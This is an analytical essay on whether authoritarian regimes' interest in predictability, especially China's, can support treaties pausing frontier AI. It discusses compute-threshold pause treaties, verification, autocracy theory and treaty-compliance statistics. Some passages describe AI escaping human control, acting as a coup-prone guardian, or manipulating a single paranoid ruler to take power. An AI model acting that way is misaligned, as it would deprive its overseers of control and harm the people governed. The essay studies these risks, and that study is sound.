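# Whether Authoritarian States' Interest in Predictability Can Anchor Cooperation on Catastrophic AI Risk

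## The question and its terms

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, comes mostly from companies in the United States and China. Many researchers think it carries a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of mass death or irreversible large-scale harm. The harm could come from people misusing the models or from loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can reliably stop them. A country that restrains its own developers puts itself at a disadvantage if its rival does not, so most plans for reducing the risk include some agreement between the United States and China. But China is an authoritarian state, meaning its citizens cannot remove the government through free and competitive elections. One common explanation of why states keep their promises is the audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers at home for breaking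 a public commitment, and a leader who doesn't answer to voters may suffer little. Some analysts reply that China's government can be held to restraint without voters, because the Communist Party has its own reasons to fear a technology it cannot control.

The best-known version of this reply is an anecdote that Max Tegmark told CNBC in late 2024, in a story reprinted as Newsio's *China's AI balancing act*. Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in AI development. He said that Elon Musk had described to him a "high level meeting" with Chinese officials in early 2023. Musk had warned them that if anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people at nearly all mental work, a superintelligence, not the Party, would control China. By Tegmark's account, some of the officials "really hadn't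 thought about that", and China issued its first AI regulations less than a month later.

This account is second-hand, and its details do not hold up well. Musk's public version is milder. NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, 'Superintelligence,' and China* reports that in a live audio discussion with two members of Congress in July 2023, Musk said the idea had seemed to resonate with senior leaders on a recent trip. Musk also admitted to "some vested interest in China", where Tesla has a factory. The officials Musk met were certainly senior. MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk's quiet, untweeted China trip* (2023) says that Musk landed in Beijing on 30 May and saw the foreign minister and the ministers in charge of commerce and technology, and Reuters reported that Musk also met a vice premier. But China had already published its draft rules on generative AI in April, according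 to a timeline by MERICS, a German institute for research on China. Butts's *Elon Musk says China is 'on team humanity'* reports that the final rules came out the day after Musk's July remarks, which was about six weeks after the trip. Earlier rules had required Chinese companies to give the government details of their algorithms since 2022, as The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) notes. Musk told the story again to US senators that September, Fortune (2023) reported, but none of these accounts includes a Chinese official's version. The anecdote is weak evidence that some powerful people listened, and it does not show that a warning changed Chinese law.

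### The claim at its strongest

The argument does not depend on the anecdote. An authoritarian regime survives by controlling information, organisations and armed force, and it can usually arrest, buy off or exile whoever threatens that control. None of this works on an AI system that nobody can stop. In a democracy, elections are supposed to make leaders care about harms to other people. On this view, self-interest is enough to make a dictator care about losing control of AI, because it would also take away the power the dictator has spent a career protecting.

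Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024) argues against the "entente" strategy, under which a coalition of democracies would reach powerful AI first and bargain from strength. An arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this one a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either crosses the finish line. If that is right, a ruler who builds AGI causes an avoidable catastrophe if the rival holds back, and gains nothing if the rival builds it, because the catastrophe comes anyway. Restraint therefore requires no trust in the rival. Davies (2024), in *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race*, quotes Tegmark's hope that each country will set national safety standards "simply for their own purposes". The two powers would turn to stopping North Korea or anyone else only afterwards.

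This whole argument depends on the ruler believing that whoever builds AGI will lose control of it. A ruler who sees a fair chance of keeping control still faces an arms race, in which a rival's success is a defeat and racing may look like the safer choice. Tegmark partly concedes this when he forecasts what officials will come to believe. At a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held on Capitol Hill around the end of April 2026, he said that incentives would align "once it becomes better known" in national security circles that the race has no winner (transcribed in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*).

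Two sceptics expect China's leaders to see AI differently. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told CNBC that similar predictions about the internet and Party rule had all proved false. She expects China to try to dominate AGI while limiting what it may do at home. Mike Gallagher, then chair of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, told Musk in the July 2023 discussion that Xi Jinping would use AI to cement "totalitarian control" even if the warnings sank in. The systems Gallagher had in mind, which help a government watch, censor, predict or police its population, can be called control-enhancing AI. A ruler's desire for control ought to make them fear frontier AI, but it also makes them want it. Theories of authoritarian rule address how a ruler might weigh the two, but the answer probably depends on who decides. In a personalist regime, an authoritarian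 regime in which party, army and family do not effectively constrain the leader, the leader's view of the technology can determine policy, and the policy can change whenever that view does.

### Three things called predictability

Analysts who say that authoritarian governments value predictability can mean different things. They may mean regime security, where no bank run, uprising or runaway AI system catches the leadership unprepared. They may mean having foreign rivals whose next move the leadership can guess. At the Sanders panel, Tegmark gave the example of Reagan and Gorbachev, who did not trust each other but could each count on the other not to start a nuclear war, since it would have been suicide. Or they may mean stable laws that firms and citizens can read to know what the state will punish.

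A ruler's interest in predictability, as a motive for restraint, is a wish to avoid surprises that threaten the regime, whether they come from technology, domestic rivals or foreign states. It does not include an interest in stable rules, because those bind the ruler. According to The Diplomat (2024), when Jack Ma's Ant Group grew too powerful, regulators blocked its stock market listing and forced it to restructure, and Ma in effect went into hiding. A published rule saying exactly when the state may do this would have protected Ma. Without one, every other founder has to be careful, which helps the Party but harms everyone else.

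Chinese AI policy is similarly loose. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, finds that Beijing repeatedly uses technology to drive growth when it feels technologically vulnerable and reasserts control when it feels strong. Companies that had planned around the light regulation of 2017 to early 2020 then faced a crackdown that lasted until late 2022. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University scholar who worked on China's AI governance principles, gave the Sanders panel a more sympathetic explanation. Law always trails technology, he said, so the state acts quickly, accepts some gaps and updates the rules later. Many regulators in democracies would agree, but a rule that the state can revise at will does not constrain it, whatever the reason for writing it that way.

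This complicates cooperation. A ruler may like having the power to stop any laboratory at will, but be much less willing to accept a law that says when a favoured laboratory must stop. Foreseeability between rivals also has to be mutual. Washington can predict Beijing's conduct only if Beijing accepts some limits that it cannot quietly rewrite, so a ruler who wants foreseeable rivals has to offer them some of the stability that the ruler withholds from firms at home.

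### What a pause power consists of

A pause power is legal authority to suspend the training, release or operation of an AI system. Liability is a legal duty to pay for, or be punished for, harm that one's product or activity causes. It works more slowly than a pause power because it mostly applies after the harm, and it deters only developers who expect a court or regulator to enforce it. Democracies use pause powers too. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced the AI company Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and Anthropic could comply only by disabling them for everyone, as Muhammad Amir recounts in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*. Legal scholars, including Zhou Hui in China, have drafted pause powers for domestic law, but the treaty proposals show the components of such a power most clearly.

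*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals published since 2023 and adds its own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which has a trigger, an authority, a scope and a check.

The trigger for a pause has two stages. First, a developer is audited during development if its model crosses a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to produce it. The pause follows only if the auditors find an unacceptable risk from loss of control, other malfunctions or malicious use. Scholefield and colleagues leave the threshold open, and the proposals they reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. The finding of risk also depends on someone's judgement, since the UK's own testing institute has said that present evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

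Under the proposed treaty, a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would make the decisions and states would enforce them. When the proposal appeared in early 2025, China had no official national institute, but five organisations there did similar work between them. The treaty would ideally cover public and private developers and both civilian and military models, and it would need both the United States and China as members to be effective. Verification would combine audits of the models' internals, customs and financial records on chip sales, remote sensing to find data centres, and on-site inspections, some at short notice.

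*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a stricter draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California research group known for its pessimism about superintelligence. It makes the halt the default, banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval for those above 10²². The paper puts DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew worldwide attention in early 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit. The limit would also have to keep falling, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, threefold each year by an estimate the paper cites. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train would take only 10²⁴ about two years later. The draft therefore lets a director-general change the thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change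 lapses after thirty days unless a council, at first just the United States and China, agrees to keep it, and each member has a veto.

The checks would stand out to a secretive government. Inspectors from both countries would be present in the data centre and approve larger training runs in writing, and either side could refuse. Any cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Whistleblower programmes and interviews with scientists would help verify the limits on research.

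Scher and colleagues admit that central monitoring of chips and researchers could serve authoritarian abuse, but they argue that the present course is worse because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. The Party might want to register every large cluster and track every leading researcher anyway, though, and for it the drawback is letting Americans watch. Whether Beijing would accept that is untested, because Scher and colleagues write that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

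### Four tests for an anchor

An interest anchors cooperation when other governments can base their own plans on it. This requires more than a ruler's unease about AI. The interest must pass four tests: existence, durability, reach and verifiability.

*Existence* means that the people who make the state's decisions hold the fear themselves. Chinese scientists who worry about loss of control are relevant evidence, but they do not make those decisions. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that concern about AI safety had begun in China's elite technical community and seemed to be gaining some traction among top policymakers. It cited a July 2024 Party document calling for AI safety oversight systems, but warned that major questions remained about what exactly the concern was.

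*Durability* means that the interest survives a new leader, a recession or a change in who leads technologically. The policy cycle gives reason to doubt that it would, because China loosens its rules when it feels behind, which is also when a country is most tempted to race. By 2025 the cycle had become hard to interpret because, as the Carnegie Endowment noted, technological confidence and the wider economy were pushing policy in opposite directions for the first time since 2017.

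*Reach* matters because a regime can be sincerely and permanently afraid of AI and still restrain the wrong thing. Its restraints have to cover the development of frontier models as well as what chatbots may say. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told The Star that California's AI law requires companies to plan for systems that escape human control or cause large numbers of deaths, while China's rules concentrate on information control and data protection. If Schaefer is right, this difference is not accidental, and China will keep policing what its models say as it develops more capable ones.

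*Verifiability* is whether the other parties to an agreement can check that a state is keeping it. Amir thinks even a narrow, conditional pause would fail for lack of verification, because AI depends on data, algorithms, computing power and talent spread across the world economy. Scher and colleagues answer that frontier training still needs thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. A good record on past treaties is only a partial substitute for verification. States tend to join agreements they would have kept anyway (the selection effect), so the record may be weak evidence that a state would keep a treaty that requires real sacrifice.

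Amir accepts that some restraints are self-enforcing. For example, requiring human authorisation for lethal force primarily protects the army that adopts the rule, whatever its enemies do. Tegmark in effect claims that a halt to uncontrollable AI is also self-enforcing. Even if it is, a government that stops its laboratories in secret gives its rivals no reason to stop theirs.

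## What theories of authoritarian rule predict about AI restraint

Whether a halt would enforce itself, as Tegmark believes, depends on what rulers want to protect and whom they fear. Political scientists have several theories of how authoritarian rulers stay in power, but most concern taxes, armies and coups. Their implications for AI are therefore inferences, some of which conflict.

### What a ruler stands to lose

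The theory most encouraging for cooperation is Olson's (1993) account of the "stationary bandit" in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*. It began with the case of Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed his subjects heavily, but most of them apparently preferred him to the roving bandits his army fought. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, so nobody has a reason to produce. A stationary bandit, who means to tax the same people next year, does better by taking only part of their income and keeping other thieves away. Such a ruler has an encompassing interest in the country, meaning that the ruler's own income rises and falls with everyone else's.

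Suppose a ruler collects a third of any increase in national income. Olson shows that the ruler will spend on public goods, things like public order that benefit everyone, until the last dollar spent raises national income by three dollars, because the ruler gets back only one of the three. If AI safety is a public good, a ruler who pays for it out of the treasury will buy too little. Rules that make developers pay are more attractive because the ruler loses only the tax on what developers spend and keeps the tax on the income their spending protects. Such a ruler therefore has little reason to oppose liability. If AI escaped control altogether, the ruler would lose everything rather than a third of the lost income.

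All of this requires a ruler with a long horizon. Olson points out that a ruler who cares only about getting through the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year, and so turns back into a roving bandit. Frontier AI may offer a similar temptation, since its military and economic benefits could arrive years before its worst dangers. Olson also argues that subjects can never fully rely on an autocrat's promise to leave their property alone, because no judge can overrule an autocrat and any autocrat may come to take a short view. A foreign government would have the same trouble relying on an autocrat's promise to keep an AI laboratory closed.

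Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) questions whether rulers try to maximise profit, since Stalin and Mao were stationary bandits and hardly behaved that way. Olson himself attributes most of the harm autocracy does to society to rulers' desire for military power, prestige and territory. Such a ruler may want frontier AI regardless of its effect on tax revenue.

Most rulers also depend on a group much smaller than the country. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes the selectorate, everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, from the winning coalition, the smallest group whose support keeps the leader in office. In the paper's example, a leader has $1,000 to spend either on a public good worth $20 to every resident or on private rewards for the coalition. A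 coalition of 100 prefers the public good, because private rewards would come to only $10 each, while a coalition of ten prefers the rewards, which would come to $100 each.

Suppose the public good is a halt to dangerous AI, and the private rewards are contracts and shares in AI companies. A leader with ten backers will halt only if each backer values the halt at more than $100, five times the figure in the example. They might, because a runaway AI would be as hard for them to escape as for anyone else. Selectorate theory therefore implies that such a leader will act on AI harms that would reach the leader's own circle but neglect those that fall only on the public.

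The theory gives more reason for hope about a ruler's ability to act. A backer who deserts to a challenger has a chance of joining the new coalition equal to the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. That chance is small in a one-party state, where many people are party members but few matter, so backers stay loyal even when the ruler treats them badly, for instance by closing a laboratory in which they have invested. But *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a critique of the theory, calls it a blunt instrument for understanding authoritarian rule, partly because the coalition and the selectorate are hard to identify where formal rules for changing leaders do not exist or do not matter. In China, for example, the winning coalition could be the seven men of the Politburo Standing Committee or several hundred senior officials and generals.

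### Enemies inside the palace

Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* separates two problems every dictator has: controlling the masses and sharing power with the elite. The elite is more dangerous, although popular uprisings get more attention. Svolik could establish how 303 authoritarian leaders lost office by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Regime insiders removed 205 of them, popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise.

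If rulers understand these odds, they should care more about who inside the regime controls frontier AI than about what it does. A security chief or company founder with sole access to the most capable model would be a new contender for power. Rulers therefore have another reason to want to be able to shut any laboratory at will.

The elite's interests may differ from the ruler's. In what Svolik calls a contested autocracy, only the allies' threat of a coup stops the ruler from taking more power. The allies therefore have a reason to slow down AI that reads officials' messages, because it would weaken this threat. An established autocrat faces no such resistance because his allies can no longer threaten him. When Svolik's book appeared in 2012, China was an example of regular, institutionalised succession, and its leaders could monitor one another through formal party bodies. Xi Jinping has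 since concentrated power and in 2018 removed the term limit on the presidency, so China's restraint now probably depends much more on what he believes. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) argue that an arrangement shares power only if breaking it would harm the ruler. An AI pause law administered by officials whom the ruler can dismiss would not meet that standard.

Armies have always posed a version of this problem, known as the guardianship dilemma, because a force strong enough to protect the ruler is also strong enough to depose the ruler. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that the usual statement of the dilemma overlooks the fact that a general who seizes power must face the same foreign enemy or rebellion the ruler was facing. In their model, the general compares the privileges of loyalty with the prize of ruling, less the cost of attempting a coup. Suppose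 ruling is worth 1, the privileges are worth 0.25, a coup attempt costs 0.30, and two in three coups succeed. With no outside enemy, a coup is worth 0.37 and loyalty 0.25, so the general rebels. If an enemy has an even chance of destroying whoever is in charge, a coup is worth 0.03 and loyalty 0.125, so the general stays loyal.

An AI system might be a worse guardian than the general. The outside enemy keeps the general loyal only because a coup brings losses that don't shrink along with the prize. Without those losses, the coup in this example is worth 0.33 and loyalty still 0.125, and no enemy, however strong, could make loyalty worth more than the coup. It isn't obvious what an AI system would lose in a coup. SuperSummary's *Nexus*, a study guide to Yuval Noah Harari's 2024 book on information networks, notes that bots are immune to fear and punishment, the usual methods of control.

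McMahon and Slantchev argue that the real danger comes from the general knowing more about the enemy than the ruler does. A ruler who underestimates the enemy gives the army too few resources to win, and one who overestimates it may give the army enough to stage a coup. AI laboratories likewise know more than their rulers about their own systems and foreign competitors, and they benefit from making the systems seem safe and the competitors seem close.

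McMahon and Slantchev also conclude that rulers do better by giving competent officers limited resources than by relying on loyal but incompetent ones, who waste what they get. By the same reasoning, a ruler would train the most capable AI available and then limit the weapons and networks it can use. That would protect the ruler, if it works, but it would disappoint treaty designers because it puts no limit on training.

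Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, adds that soldiers can also betray a ruler by doing nothing during an uprising. Svolik recounts, for example, that in December 1989 the Romanian army stopped using force against protesters, and Nicolae Ceaușescu was under arrest within three days. Any ruler who remembers this will see the appeal of automated police that cannot refuse an order. Harari (2019), in *Why technology favors tyranny*, thought this obedience was the danger, because AI "will probably always obey its human masters".

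### One person to manipulate

By the time he wrote *Nexus*, Harari was less sure that AI would obey. In an interview about the book, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he says that an AI trying to take power in the United States might win over the president but would still face Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media and large companies. In an autocracy, it would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual". He also says that autocrats have usually had most to fear from their own subordinates, which Svolik's figures support. A ruler who gives AI too much power, he warns, may become its puppet.

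This is the best theoretical reason to expect autocrats to fear AI more than democratic leaders do, but autocrats may not know that they are easier to capture. Autocracy also makes them harder to warn. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, in *Political Life Cycles*, assume that supporters tell a leader what they think the leader wants to hear, because the leader can replace them. An official whose career depends on an AI programme is therefore unlikely to report that the system has begun to mislead its users. An AI would also capture a ruler by controlling what the ruler reads, so the ruler might be the last to find out. Musk's conversation in Beijing, if it went as Tegmark tells it, is an example of a warning that had to come from a foreign businessman.

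Suspicion could protect some rulers, because a leader who expects betrayal from everyone can set several agencies to check an AI's advice and one another's. But a leader who trusts nobody may also prefer an AI to human advisers because it has no personal ties to the army. CleanTechnica (2024) reports Harari's own fear that a paranoid dictator might give a fallible AI unlimited power, including over nuclear strikes. In the Spotmedia interview, Harari also accepts that AI could make centralised rule work better than it did in the Soviet Union, where officials could not process all the information they collected. A ruler will notice this everyday benefit more easily than the danger, which may never become visible.

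### Racing or pausing: an example with invented numbers

A small model illustrates how these considerations trade off. In it, a ruler who cares only about staying in power chooses between racing a rival to build more capable AI and joining the rival in a pause. The numbers are invented, so only the differences between cases are informative.

A ruler who races has to survive three dangers: losing control of the AI (*a*), falling behind the rival with fatal results (*b*), and overthrow at home in spite of the new AI (*d₁*). The chance of surviving all three is

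(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *d₁*).

A ruler who pauses has to survive overthrow at home without the new AI (*d₀*), and the possibility that the rival cheats undetected (*c*) and that the cheating proves fatal (*L*). The chance of surviving is

(1 − *cL*)(1 − *d₀*).

Let *a* = 0.05, *b* = 0.15, *d₁* = 0.05, *d₀* = 0.10 and *L* = 0.5. A ruler who races then has a 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.95, or about 77%, chance of staying in power. A ruler who pauses has a 90% chance if there is no cheating, and the chance falls as the risk of cheating rises. The last column of the table gives the risk of cheating at which racing and pausing are equally likely to keep the ruler in power. The ruler should pause if the risk is lower than that.

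| Case (all numbers invented) | Survival if racing | Survival in a pause without cheating | Pause wins if the chance of cheating is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 77% | 90% | 30% |
| Greater danger of losing control (*a* = 0.15) | 69% | 90% | 47% |
| Ruler keeps surveillance AI during the pause (*d₀* = 0.05) | 77% | 95% | 39% |
| New AI is better at preventing overthrow (*d₁* = 0.02) | 79% | 90% | 24% |

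Fear of losing control makes the ruler more tolerant of imperfect verification, as Tegmark would expect. Better AI tools for domestic control make the ruler less tolerant, because a pause then gives up more security at home. Letting the ruler keep surveillance systems under an agreement restores some of that tolerance but harms the people under surveillance. If undetected cheating were always fatal (*L* = 1), the starting threshold would fall from 30% to 15%.

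The model leaves out any harm that the ruler survives, so an engineered pandemic that killed millions but left the regime in power would not count against racing. In Olson's theory, the ruler would have some reason to avoid such a pandemic, because the deaths would reduce tax revenue.

### When restraint becomes the better choice

Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more optimistic in *The Manhattan Trap*, but they reason about states, not rulers. They grant the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that racing would be disastrous under these assumptions. A rival that understood the stakes might attack the data centres before the project finished. An AI that could defeat any army would also threaten its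 makers if they lost control of it, and they would have the least time to learn how to control it if its capability jumped suddenly enough to produce a decisive advantage. If they did keep control, the few people in charge would have enough power to take over their own country.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the AI race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back unless it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustrative payoffs for the AI race, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, which fits their claim that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

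In another example from the same paper, an agreement would need much better verification. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if the United States does not. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it will race unless the chance of China building one falls below 10%. How good verification must be therefore depends heavily on how dangerous each side thinks racing is.

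The dilemma a ruler faces also depends on enemies at home. Suppose that in the invented starting case the rival has paused. A ruler who races in secret no longer has to fear being overtaken, but still has a 5% chance of losing control of the AI and a 5% chance of being overthrown. The ruler's chance of survival is therefore 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, compared with 90% for keeping the agreement. Cheating is better by a quarter of a percentage point, so this ruler is in a prisoner's dilemma. The trust dilemma returns when the danger of losing control exceeds about 5%, which is roughly what the new AI adds to the ruler's security at home. If the new AI cuts the risk of overthrow to 2%, the danger has to exceed about 8%. If the ruler may keep surveillance AI during the pause and it works as well as anything newer, any danger of losing control is enough to restore the trust dilemma. The whole argument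 therefore depends heavily on the size of that domestic benefit, which researchers can at least try to measure in countries that already use AI for surveillance.

Monitoring thorough enough to reveal cheating often reveals military secrets too, which is how Coe and Vaynman explain why arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman cite this explanation but think superintelligence is a favourable case, because the data centres would be visible from outside and a project could stay separate from the ordinary economy. They concede that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would make this harder. An authoritarian government also has political secrets to protect, such as who really commands the security services. If inspections raised the risk of overthrow during the pause from 10% to 12%, the invented ruler would tolerate only a 26% chance of cheating, down from 30%. The inspections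 would have to reduce the chance of cheating enough to offset that added risk.

Katzke and Futerman do not expect public promises to do much to restrain states, because states care more about survival than about any loss of credibility. If they are right, an autocrat's lack of audience costs is less of a handicap in an agreement on AI than in an ordinary treaty.

### Misinformed rulers and short horizons

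The trust dilemma depends on states being well informed, and theories of authoritarian rule give reasons to doubt that authoritarian rulers are. A pause can survive some mistakes, though. If the ruler in the starting case believes that AI can never escape control, the tolerable chance of cheating falls from 30% to 21%, but the ruler still has a reason to pause because the rival might win. A ruler whose advisers say that the rival has almost no chance of winning (*b* = 0.02) will accept only a 3% chance of cheating. Flattery about the race could therefore do more damage than ignorance about runaway AI, at least where the rival is the bigger threat. These figures also imply that a state may agree to a pause simply because it is behind, which is an ordinary motive for arms control but disappears when the state catches up.

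A ruler near the end of a career may leave office before much of the danger from AI arrives. Suppose only half of it would arrive in time to affect the ruler. This halves *a*, *b* and *L* but leaves the risk of overthrow unchanged, and the tolerable chance of cheating by the rival drops to 19%. If only a fifth of the danger would arrive in time, racing gives 91%, and the ruler does better by racing even if the rival never cheats.

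Long tenure can also favour restraint. Melnick and colleagues find that leaders provide fewer public goods the longer they stay, though the effect is small compared with the differences between political systems. Their theory also predicts that the risk of removal falls with tenure, as leaders gradually replace the supporters they distrust. A secure ruler gains less from new surveillance. If the risk of overthrow were 2% when racing and 3% when pausing, the invented ruler would accept a 37% chance of cheating. An old ruler might therefore be secure enough not to need the race, but might also be too old to fear its results, and theory alone cannot settle which matters more.

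Olson thought that an heir could give a ruler reason to care about the more distant future, so subjects had good reason to wish their king a long life and a dynasty. By this reasoning, the authoritarian rulers with the most reason to worry about AI's later dangers are the Gulf monarchs and the Kim family in North Korea, but none of them has a frontier AI developer to restrain.

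## Statistical studies of regime type and treaty compliance

No treaty yet restricts the development of frontier AI, so there is no record of which states comply with such treaties. But political scientists have spent decades comparing how democracies and autocracies make threats, cooperate, join treaties and seek nuclear weapons. Their results give some idea of how much less credible a government's commitments are when it doesn't answer to voters, and whether anything else can make up for that lack of accountability.

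### Audience costs, with and without voters

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on. Suppose that a leader would lose 3 by going to war (the numbers are invented). If the loss from backing down is 1, the leader will eventually back down, and the rival can ignore the threat. If it is 4, the leader would rather fight, so the rival has to take the threat seriously. Voters can remove a leader more easily than plotters can, so many scholars concluded that democracies face higher audience costs and make more credible threats.

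The same reasoning applies to treaties, but the audience must first find out about the violation. If secretly breaking an AI treaty is worth 3 to a leader and exposure would carry a domestic audience cost of 4, the leader complies only if the chance of exposure is above 75%. If the audience cost is only 1, the leader cheats even when exposure is certain. Audience costs therefore depend on verification and cannot replace it. A leader's fear of losing control of AI also makes cheating less attractive. If that fear cuts the gain from 3 to 0.5, an audience cost of 1 is enough to deter cheating whenever the chance of exposure is above 50%.

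In *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), the political scientist Jessica Weeks argued that many autocrats also face an audience, the elite, whose members can punish the leader if they can conspire without his police finding out and can expect to keep their jobs afterwards. Soviet officials met both conditions when they removed Khrushchev in 1964. Khrushchev did not personally control the KGB, and nearly all the top officials kept their posts. Kim Il Sung, by contrast, once purged seventeen of the twenty-six members of North Korea's Politburo, and foreigners had no reason to think that anyone left could punish him.

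Weeks tested this on military disputes between 1946 and 1999 by examining whether the target of a threat or use of force responded with military action. Targets should do so less often when they believe the threat. Weeks used logistic regression, which estimates how each of several factors changes the odds of an event. With factors such as relative power and shared borders held constant, the estimated chance of a military response was about 27% when the challenger was a democracy, and about the same when it was a single-party state or a monarchy in which the ruling family can check the king. It was 48% when the challenger was a personalist regime.

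Single-party rule thus did not seem to be a disadvantage. But Weeks was studying threats, and the elite's motive for punishing a leader may not carry over to an AI treaty. Officials dislike a failed bluff because it damages the country's reputation or reveals incompetence. But they might well approve of a secret AI project that broke a treaty and put China ahead. A party elite would enforce the treaty only if its members thought cheating was reckless or feared the consequences of exposure.

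### How large is the democratic advantage?

Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, re-examined the datasets most often used to show that democratic threats work better, and found few successful democratic threats in them. The usual measure is whether the target responds with force, which is a poor test of whether a threat worked because a government can hold back without giving in. In a dataset of explicit demands backed by force, democracies succeeded no more often than other states. Weeks used the same measure, so the objection also applies to her finding that single-party states match democracies. That finding may partly mean that neither group has much of an advantage.

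Gibler and Hutchison (2011) point out that democracies rarely have territorial disputes, which are especially likely to lead to war. Democratic leaders can therefore choose more carefully when to stake their reputations, and a comparison of regimes that ignores this will probably attribute to democracy results that come from easier disputes.

Case studies of crises since 1945 also count against audience cost theory. Leaders mostly avoid threats they cannot back out of, and authoritarian governments threatened by democracies do not seem to think about audience costs the way theorists do. If so, Beijing may not find Washington's commitments much more credible because American leaders answer to voters. Elections also do not always encourage leaders to keep promises. Democracies violate bilateral investment treaties, which protect foreign investors, as often as other states, apparently because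 siding with voters against the investors is popular.

Audience costs may still exist but depend less on elections. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (2018) found that a free press and the rules for appointing or removing a leader also affect them. China lacks a free press, and the end of its presidential term limit weakened its rules for replacing a leader. Even so, if democratic promises are only slightly more credible than others, an authoritarian ruler's self-interest has to make up a smaller difference in credibility than the original theory implied.

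### Cooperation between unlike governments

An agreement between the United States and China would join a democracy to an autocracy, and older research suggests that such pairs have the most difficulty cooperating. Leeds (1999), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, used a game-theoretic model in which leaders differ in how credibly they can commit, how well they can withstand a failed policy and how easily they can adjust when circumstances change. In the model, two democracies, or two autocracies, cooperate more readily than one of each. Leeds found evidence for this in COPDAB, a dataset of friendly and hostile events between states. Davis and Leeds (1999), in *Beneath the Surface*, also concluded from events between 1953 and 1978 that regime type affects the full range of dealings between states, not only whether they fight. But democracies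 and communist states were then on opposite sides of the Cold War, so it is hard to tell how much of the friction came from their institutions.

In *Autocracies and International Cooperation* (2014), Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez argued that single-party regimes resemble democracies in ways that help cooperation, because their leaders answer to a party, cannot change policy as freely and are easier for outsiders to understand. Their evidence supported the idea that these regimes cooperate more than other autocracies. Similarly, *Credible Autocracies* (Perry 2021) found that pairs of party-dominated regimes had military disputes about as often as pairs of democracies.

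Recent work on trade is less favourable to single-party regimes. Tarlea and Weiler (2025), in *What Drives International Cooperation?*, examined 1,567 documents that governments submitted to the World Trade Organization during the Doha Round, the failed trade talks of 2000 to 2012. They counted two countries as cooperating if the pair made a joint statement or registered support for each other, and estimated first whether each pair cooperated and then how much. Democracies cooperated more than other states only with partners they traded with heavily, including authoritarian ones. The differences between types of autocracy were negligible.

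Tarlea and Weiler attribute their result to exporters, who lobby for agreements that open markets. The United States and China trade heavily, but a pause on frontier AI would close a market, and the companies with the most at stake would probably lobby against it. Joint statements are also much easier to make than sacrifices, so the study provides little evidence about whether governments would honour an agreement that required sacrifices.

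The most encouraging recent argument concerns the leader's views more than the type of regime. A familiar idea about democracies is that voters trust a hawk who makes peace because a hawk would not do it without good reason. In *To Agree or Not to Agree*, Goldfien (2025) argues that a ruler without voters does not need this credibility, and therefore expects the autocrats who make peace to be doves, who want it and are free to pursue it. Even a powerful party elite should not change this, because its members usually know enough about foreign affairs to judge a deal for themselves.

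Goldfien illustrates the argument with Reagan and Gorbachev at the end of the Cold War, and with Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat in the peace between Israel and Egypt. Each deal was between a democratic hawk and an autocratic dove, so democracies and autocracies can clearly reach agreements. Because both cases ended in peace, they cannot show how often autocratic doves tried and failed. They also give little reason to expect cooperation from an autocrat who is not a dove.

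### Treaties that states would have kept anyway

The selection effect is a more basic problem for studies of compliance. In a hypothetical group of a hundred states, twenty want a certain weapon and eighty do not. A treaty bans the weapon, but joining it changes no state's behaviour.

| Invented example | Join the treaty | Stay out |
|---|---|---|
| States that do not want the weapon | 76 | 4 |
| States that want it and build it | 4 | 16 |
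| Share that build the weapon | 5% | 80% |

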